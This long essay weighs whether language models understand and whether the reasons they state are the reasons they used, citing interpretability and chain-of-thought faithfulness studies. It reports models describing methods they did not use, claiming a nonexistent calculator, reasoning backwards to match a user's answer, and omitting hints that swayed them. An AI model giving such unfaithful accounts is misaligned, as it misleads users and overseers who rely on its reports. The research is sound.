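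Queloz and Beckmann could accept this result. They say they are adapting the concept of understanding to suit AI models, so that it helps people decide which outputs to trust, and people are right to trust calculators. They could add that a calculator's understanding is extremely narrow. But a model can have sound circuitry without treating the grounds as reasons, and someone who denies that a calculator understands anything will think the proposal describes reliable mechanisms well but shouldn't call them understanding.

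Beckmann and Queloz try to explain how a model's internal states could be correct or incorrect. They draw on Mollo and Millière's argument that training selects internal states for what they do, and so gives them functions. If a feature has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, then it is an error for that feature to be active when Claude describes its own body. But this kind of error does not require reasons, since a kidney can also fail to perform its function without having reasons.

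Internal evidence could still help show whether a model meets the stronger requirement. Suppose a user objects that the blossom poem has a six-syllable last line, and the model withdraws the word "haiku". Researchers could check whether the objection changed the internal count that had led the model to call the poem a haiku, or only activated a tendency to agree with whoever objects. They could also check whether that count shaped the reason the model gave. Queloz and Beckmann report that when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had done an addition, it described a different method from the one it had used.

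## Whether the reasons a model gives are the reasons it used

After Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, researchers at Anthropic asked it how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. The researchers' attribution graph showed that it had instead used two pathways, neither of which carried a 1. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other found the last digit using a memorised table of one-digit sums. Claude combined the two results to get 95.

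Claude's explanation worked as a justification, because carrying the 1 is a sound way to show that the answer is 95. It was partly accurate as a report of how Claude had reached that answer. The 6 and the 9 did determine the last digit, but the explanation left out the estimate and included carrying the 1, a step the researchers did not find.

So citing a correct ground for an answer, reaching the answer because of that ground, and knowing that one did so are three different things. A chick sexer who can't describe the shape she looks for responds to it without being able to cite it. A model might respond to a ground and cite it without knowing that it responded to it. If it counts the syllables of the printer poem and then writes "I counted the syllables", but would have written the same sentence if it had gone by the season word, its report is true only by luck.

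Language models are especially likely to give reasons they did not use, because their training text is full of explanations that people wrote. Someone explaining why a poem is a haiku will usually mention syllables, so a model learns to mention them too, however it classifies poems. The Anthropic researchers think Claude similarly learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do addition by a different process.

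Suppose, using invented numbers, that an editor thinks her assistant is equally likely to count syllables or go by the season word. If he counts, there is a 90 per cent chance that he will cite the syllables when she asks for his reason. If he goes by the season word, the chance is only 30 per cent, because he will often admit that the poem sounded right. When he cites the syllables, the probability that he counted them rises from 50 per cent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75 per cent. Now suppose a model cites the syllables 98 per cent of the time if it counts them and 95 per cent of the time if it doesn't. When it cites them, the probability that it counted rises from 50 per cent to only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent.

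"I counted the syllables" is itself a description, and it is true if counting the syllables produced the answer. The way people usually explain such answers is only a signal of how the answer was produced. To find out whether a model's report depends on the actual process or on the usual explanation, a tester needs a contrast case, in which the model does something other than what people would normally say they did. The sum turned out to be such a case. But it is only one sum, done by a fairly small model, and "how did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, as it often is in a classroom.

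### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have produced that answer. A chain of thought is text a model writes before its answer. The model reads this text when choosing later tokens, so the text could contribute to the answer.

The reasons a model gives are sometimes the ones it used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the same researchers found that it worked out the square root of 64, as its chain of thought said. Its chain of thought was much less accurate when the problem involved the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. In another, it had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by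 5, and reported a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the chain of thought led to the new one.

When a chain of thought improves an answer, the improvement may come from something other than its words. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the words with rows of dots. In one task, a network received a list of numbers such as 01, 10, 73 and 27 and had to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, keeping only the last digit of each total. Here 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10. A small network failed on long lists when it had to answer at once, but scored 100 per cent when dots came before the answer.

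Each dot gives the network another position at which to calculate, even though the dots contain no information about the numbers. The network can add the first and second numbers at one dot and the first and third at the next, and a later layer can check whether another number completes any of these pairs. It learned to do this only after special training that included written-out sums it could do in parallel. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which had no such training, did no better with dots than without them.

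*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports Greenblatt's finding that recent large models, unlike earlier ones, benefit from filler without special training. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require combining three facts rose from 18 to 34 per cent with 300 tokens of counting before the answer.

Filler can't replace every chain of thought, because it lets a model do more calculations in parallel but not a longer series in which each depends on the last. A longer series requires the model to write down intermediate results and read them back. Pfau and colleagues use complexity theory to argue that a model with filler can still solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems, whereas a long enough chain of thought can take it beyond that class. So on some hard problems the text must carry information that the model uses, though not necessarily in a form that a reader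 would understand.

### Training on the wrong reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether the reasoning a model trains on has to make sense (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). Reasoning in ordinary English is hard to check for validity, so they trained small networks from scratch on mazes, each with its solution and the steps a standard search procedure called A* took to find it.

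A* gives each cell of the maze a score, *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls. A cell three steps from the start, with the goal four columns and two rows away, scores 3 + 6 = 9. A* always explores the cell with the lowest score next. Because its rules are exact, a program can check every line of a network's working.

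The researchers then trained other networks on working swapped between mazes, so it was unrelated to the maze it accompanied. These networks did about as well as those trained on correct working, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Any benefit from the swapped working therefore didn't come from information about how to solve the maze it accompanied. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper by the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning.

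This doesn't establish that a network trained on correct working ignores it. More relevantly, such networks often found a correct path after producing invalid working. Further training that rewarded correct paths made the networks more accurate but did not consistently make their working more valid. Developers train many reasoning models similarly, rewarding the final answer but not the text before it. However, a search log for a maze is very different from a chain of thought in English, written by a model already trained on trillions of words.

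### Steps that make little difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much individual steps matter in models that people actually use. They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a chain of thought, made the model answer immediately after that step, and recorded how much its confidence in its original final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

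score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.70 in the first case and from 0.50 to 0.40 in the second, the step's score is ½ (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15. The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average.

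In a later revision of the paper, nearly 60 per cent of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote for a set of mathematics problems were decorative. The share was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were checks of earlier work, which change nothing when they confirm a correct result. But the models sometimes ignored a correct check even after the researchers had put errors into the steps before it. The researchers could make the models follow the check in up to about 51 per cent of such cases by adjusting the models' internal states.

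These percentages probably overstate how much of the text has no effect on the answer. Because the model has to answer immediately after the step, a step that sets up later work may score close to zero. Later steps did tend to score higher. A model might also disregard an altered number because it detects the error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

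They also removed steps, which gives firmer evidence. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but quickly lost accuracy when the researchers removed the highest-scoring ones. Essential and dispensable steps are mixed together, and a reader can't easily tell them apart.

### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in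 about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (2026) builds on that design with six kinds of hint. They include a citation of a Stanford professor, a claim that the model gave the same answer in an earlier conversation, and a stolen answer key. For each question, all six hints point to the same randomly chosen wrong answer, so differences in results between the hints can't be due to how tempting that answer was.

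*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a reason directly into a model's chain of thought. Where Einstein would be a natural answer to a question, the researchers insert the thought that the model should avoid him because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The inserted thought affected the answers, which is evidence that models use what is in a chain of thought. But the models tended not to disclose its influence.

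Leaving out a hint is not always misleading. A student who accepts an answer from a professor, then finds a good argument for it, might reasonably give only the argument. Omitting the hints in *Lie to Me* is harder to excuse because they point to wrong answers, so an argument that leads to one must contain a mistake.

A tester can also look for a hidden shortcut without knowing what it is. *Right Answer, Wrong Reasoning* (2026), from the German research centre MCML, describes a method by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues that cuts off a chain of thought at various points and makes the model answer. A model that already has the answer from a loophole in the test tends to succeed early, whereas one that is solving the problem needs most of its reasoning. A model can also answer an easy problem early, so the method works best when the tester knows how much reasoning the problem should take.

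### The case for taking stated reasons seriously

Beger and colleagues found that the grids models produced in the ConceptARC puzzles nearly always matched the rules the models gave, even when the grids were wrong. This is the best evidence that models follow the reasons they state. The wrong grids are stronger evidence than the correct ones, because a model that wrote a plausible rule beside an unrelated grid would rarely make the mistakes that the rule predicts.

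But a match between a rule and an output doesn't show that the model used the rule. Claude's account of carrying the 1 also matches its answer, because the method it described and the one it used both give 95. The models in ConceptARC wrote the rule as part of their answer, not in their chain of thought, so they could have fitted it to a grid they had already worked out some other way. The stated rules are still informative, because a user who knows the rule can usually predict the grid, including its mistakes.

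Another defence is that the critical studies are out of date. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the results of a 2025 study by Apple researchers to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. But the Apple study was about accuracy. It reported that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough, and a model could overcome that problem without its chain of thought becoming any more faithful.

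Bubeck's point that results from small or old models may not hold for the best current ones also applies to the studies of faithfulness. But the reasoning of newer models isn't always easier to follow from their text. Filler tokens helped the newer commercial models but not the older ones, so the newer models can do more of their calculation without writing it out.

Outsiders can't easily check the leading models either, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could read the chain of thought behind a famous mathematical proof by an OpenAI model, but OpenAI had released a rewritten summary instead. A user who reads a summary therefore has to trust that it matches the chain of thought, and that the chain of thought matches the process that produced the answer.

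### Internal states that a model can put into words

A model can report its reasons accurately only if the internal states that produce its answers can also affect what it writes about them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such states in Claude. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the model's internal state would affect its chance of producing each word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged these estimates over a thousand texts to get a direction for each word, which represents the model's general readiness to produce it.

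With these directions, the researchers can list the words that the model is ready to output but hasn't. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. As it counted, the directions for "halfway" and "done" became active, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. The model also used these states in its reasoning. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally.

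So a model can report some of the states it reasons with. This answers the objection that a model's account of itself can only imitate human explanations, but it doesn't show that any particular account is accurate. Most of the model's processing happens outside these states, possibly including pathways like the one that estimated 92. The method is also approximate, and its basic form detects only concepts that a single token can express.

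### People also misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know why they did something. In one of their own studies, they asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

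Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment from 1931 that closely resembles the tests with planted hints. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Most of them soon thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came from imagining monkeys swinging through trees.

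According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain such choices using common beliefs about what usually causes what. In several studies, outsiders who were only told about the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people, like models, learn to explain themselves partly from other people's explanations. When a person's explanation is correct, it may be because the common belief happens to be true of them. Similarly, the model that counts syllables is correct when it gives that explanation, but it would have given the same explanation even if it didn't count them.

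Critics replied that this conclusion is too strong. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they work through a problem. Their reports become unreliable when someone asks afterwards about causes they never noticed. A person adding numbers on paper knows that she carried the 1, but she may not know why she chose the stockings on the right.

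Chains of thought don't fit neatly on either side of that contrast. A model writes one while it works, like a person thinking aloud, but it can still leave out a hint it used or falsely claim to have used a calculator. We can't tell from the numbers whether models are worse than people, because the tasks and the ways of counting differ. In the hint tests, though, both often fail to mention what influenced them, and the difference there looks like one of degree.

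People and models differ more in what happens after they give a reason. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that outside support may be part of what makes a person's abilities coherent. Suppose an editor says she rejected the blossom poem because of its syllable count, when in fact she was tired of blossoms. Her colleagues will now expect her to accept the printer poem, and will object if she doesn't. Her stated reason may then come to govern how she judges the next poem, even though it wasn't why she rejected the first. A model's stated reason can affect its later answers in the same conversation, but not in the next one unless the system saves it.

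Training may be able to do some of what the editor's colleagues do. Gurnee et al. trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared among its unspoken internal states in those situations, and when the researchers removed those states, most of the improvement disappeared.

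## Whether reliable output is enough

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen their stockings, but the mistake did them no harm because all four pairs were identical. Some people think that how a language model arrives at its answers doesn't matter either, as long as the answers are right. Queloz and Beckmann call these people "indifferentists" and say that more people act on this view than defend it in print. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI came close to defending it when he told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what models can do than about how they do it.

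### Answers that someone can check

The best example for the view that reliable output is enough is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that it relies on very complex statistical associations that nobody has identified, though they seem to work. A biologist who doubts a predicted structure can determine the actual structure in a laboratory. If the two match, it would be odd for her to reject the prediction because she doesn't know how AlphaFold made it.

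Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, generalises the point with an old distinction between discovering a hypothesis and justifying it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and the daydream itself needs no justification. Duede argues that being unable to follow a neural network's workings doesn't matter when its output is used to suggest a hypothesis, but does when people treat the output as a finding in its own right.

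But biologists often use AlphaFold to avoid doing the experiment. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) disputes that scientists trust AlphaFold mainly because they can test its predictions, or trust the weather model SEEDS because they can wait two weeks and check the temperature. AlphaFold's developers had theoretical reasons to expect reliable predictions before anyone had tested them on a large scale. And a farmer can use a two-week forecast today only if she can trust it without checking it. So the case for indifference is strong only if someone checks the answer before relying on it.

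Indifference also makes sense if a signal and the defining feature always occur together in the cases that will come up. In a town where this is true of inflamed throats and the angina bacillus, a doctor who only looks at throats will make the same diagnoses as one who tests for the bacillus. But she needs some reason to think the two will keep occurring together. A thousand past patients are a good reason as long as new patients come from the same town and catch the same diseases, but a poor one after a visitor brings in a virus that also inflames throats.

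People who judge models only by their answers can still learn a good deal about what those answers depend on. In the podcast episode *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), Carlini, a security researcher, discusses a version of GPT-3.5 that plays chess well given only the list of moves so far. He recommends looking only at such a system's inputs and outputs. Yet because the model almost always makes legal moves, he infers that something inside it accurately models the board.

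Carlini also describes a test in which the same chess position is reached either through a normal game between strong players or through a string of absurd moves. After the absurd moves, the model still usually plays legal moves, but very strange ones, because it learned to continue games in the way they had been going. Apart from a few rules, such as the one on castling, how good a move is depends on the position, not on the style of the earlier moves. The model was relying on that style, and nobody would have found this out from ordinary games.

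### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, the neural networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

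The project rejected the neural networks anyway, because another program had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. That program was less accurate, but people could read its rules. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about the project, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

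High accuracy on the records hid the danger because the records showed only what happened to patients after treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die if they receive intensive care and 25 per cent would die at home. If 1,000 of them receive intensive care, about 50 will die, and a model that predicts a 5 per cent risk will match the records. But if a hospital relied on that prediction and sent the 1,000 patients home, about 250 would die. The hospital needs to know the 25 per cent risk, but a model that predicted it would look badly wrong when checked against the records.

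So the dangerous model scored better on the test. Holding some records back for testing wouldn't have helped, since those patients had received the same care. The useful comparison would have been with asthmatic patients treated at home, but the hospitals had made sure there were few of them, and researchers could hardly create more by withholding treatment.

The researchers assumed, without inspecting the neural networks, that they had learned the asthma rule. This was reasonable, since logistic regression had learned it too. They could have corrected that problem by retraining the networks without the information about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned to recommend sending them home.

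Later work supported this worry. Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients from the same project to train a newer kind of model, in which doctors can read the effect of each feature from a graph. The model learned the asthma rule and also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The readable model scored 0.857 on these records, slightly better than any other method they compared, so in this case doctors didn't have to give up accuracy to see what the model had learned.

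An indifferentist can reply that the old networks' output was not reliable. They were good at predicting who would die under the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. This reply is fair. The case refutes the assumption that a good score shows the answers will be right when people use them, but not the view that right answers are enough. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar position on medical models generally. He considers their opacity a problem to the extent that it might keep them from working well beyond their original data or keep doctors from making good decisions with them.

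### Doing without the word "understanding"

Deflationists hold that people should describe language models in statistical or mathematical terms and stop saying that the models understand things. Unlike an indifferentist, a deflationist may care very much how a model produces an answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses "deflationist" for anyone who denies that language models have any mental states, but points out that most critics focus on one capacity. Bender and Koller, for instance, deny only that the models understand meaning.

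One argument for deflationism is that people apply cognitive words too readily. In 1976, in a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" misled people, most of all themselves. He suggested calling it "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. Subbarao Kambhampati follows this advice when he describes what reasoning models do as "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching.

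McDermott's advice is sound, but it leaves open that a program might deserve to be described as understanding. The claim that models *only* match patterns is harder to defend. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people also rely heavily on pattern recognition, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing. The claim is also too vague to settle much, because a model that recognizes a haiku could be matching the five-seven-five syllable pattern or just a mention of blossoms.

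Murray Shanahan, whom Queloz and Beckmann list among the deflationists, wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Many people gave this remark a reductionist reading, which Shanahan rejects in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He explains that a language model, in the strict sense, is only the next-token predictor, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. His concern is with how people use words, and he makes no claim about what such systems ultimately are.

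### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann argue that deflationists will end up using the concept of understanding whatever they call it. Their "reintroduction argument" has roughly four premises:

1. People who use models have to tell trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones in new cases.
2. Mathematical descriptions of a model don't separate the two, because they are true of both.
3. Track records don't separate them either, because they don't show which past cases are relevantly similar to the new one.
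4. Any vocabulary that does separate them restores the distinction between understanding and parroting.

The conclusion is that a deflationist who gives users what they need has reintroduced the concept of understanding in all but name.

The first premise concerns people such as a doctor with a puzzling patient, a judge who receives a sentencing recommendation, or a professor deciding whether to send students to an AI tutor. They have to choose between models and between answers from the same model, so a general verdict on all models is of little use to them. The second premise is true because the same kinds of multiplication produce both good diagnoses and absurd ones. A complete list of the calculations would not, by itself, show whether the model relied on the structure of the disease or on superficial wording.

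The pneumonia records illustrate the third premise. Suppose a doctor wonders whether to believe a model that calls an asthmatic patient low risk. She looks up its record on past asthmatic patients and finds it excellent. She should have looked for asthmatic patients who stayed at home, but she would know this only if she knew that treatment explained the good results. In Queloz and Beckmann's example, the doctor hopes to get that kind of causal knowledge from the model.

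For the fourth premise, suppose she asks instead about the process behind the answer. She might ask whether the answer would change if the causes of the illness were different, or whether it would stay the same under changes that shouldn't matter. She might ask whether it fits what the model says about the course and treatment of the disease, or whether the model has found a rule that covers many cases. Each question corresponds to a philosophical theory of understanding. She could say she is looking for "structure-tracking pattern-matching", but if she trusts the models that have it and distrusts the rest, she is using the phrase much as other people use "understanding".

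The third premise seems too strong. The doctor could group past patients in several plausible ways, such as by age, treatment or other illnesses, and check whether the model did well in every group. This would give her some reason to trust it, even without a full theory of the disease. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to trust it. Evidence from inside a model leaves a similar gap, because an attribution graph describes one past answer and someone still has to judge which new cases resemble it. Queloz and Beckmann partly accept this, since they say any claim about a model's understanding must specify a range of cases and gives only provisional grounds for trust.

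A critic can also accept the whole distinction but speak of robust generalisation instead of understanding. The computational linguist Tal Linzen told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. Queloz and Beckmann reply that if "robust generalisation" merely summarises past scores, it has the same problem as track records. If it means that something lasting in the model will produce right answers in new cases, then it guides trust as the concept of understanding does, and they say the critic has "effectively conceded the debate".

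She has conceded only the weak requirement, that it matters whether answers depend on the grounds. She hasn't accepted that a model recognises anything as a reason or has a mind, and many deflationists care mostly about denying those two claims.

She also has a practical reason to prefer the duller phrase. People who hear that someone understands preeclampsia expect her to be able to explain it as well as diagnose it, and Queloz and Beckmann themselves warn that models often have one of these abilities without the other. They propose keeping the concept's link with trust but dropping the assumption that the abilities go together. *Deflating Deflationism* also takes a middle position, accepting talk of mental states in models where it is metaphysically undemanding. Philosophers can work with an adapted concept, but a doctor who reads in an advertisement that a model "understands" preeclampsia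 will probably take the word in its usual sense.

A further objection is that needing a concept doesn't show that anything satisfies it. A deflationist could accept the distinction between understanding and parroting and still say that every language model parrots. Queloz and Beckmann don't claim that the reintroduction argument rules this out. They say that a concept can be indispensable and still not fit models as it stands, and they use evidence of sound circuitry, such as the mechanisms for addition, to show that some models satisfy their adapted version for some tasks. They could add that "no model understands" doesn't help someone choose between models. But trusting none of them may be good advice for some tasks, and only evidence about particular models can show where that advice is wrong.

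### When the grounds matter in practice

An editor can count the syllables of a haiku in a few seconds, so for a single poem it hardly matters how her model judged it. With 10,000 submissions, she can check a random sample to estimate how many the model got wrong, but she won't know which of the unchecked poems it misjudged. The estimate also may not hold next year if the magazine announces a special issue on office life and the submissions stop mentioning blossoms. She would then need to know whether the model counts syllables, or check a new sample.

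Relying on a model can change the conditions that made it accurate. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because a model classified them as low risk, they would lose the hospital care that had made them low risk. The model's predictions would still match the old records, but more of the new patients would die.

Some answers are also impossible to check. If a doctor admits a patient and he recovers, she will never know whether he would have recovered at home. No experiment can show a judge what the right sentence was. Answers in mathematics and programming are easier to check, since people or software can verify a proof and anyone can run a program. But a program that passes its tests may still fail on an input nobody tried, so it still matters whether the model that wrote it solved the problem or only satisfied the tests. Mitchell wants models to give "the right answer for the right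 reason" so that people can trust them in areas where people can't verify the results.

Users who can't look inside a model can still test what its answers depend on. Queloz and Beckmann recommend trying unfamiliar cases, making changes that shouldn't affect the answer, and making changes that should. Someone could have done this with the pneumonia networks by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predicted risks. The project's records described each patient by 46 features, so testing them one at a time would have been quick, though any of the 1,035 pairs of features might also interact. The tester would still have needed to know enough medicine to see that the networks were wrong to predict a lower risk with asthma.
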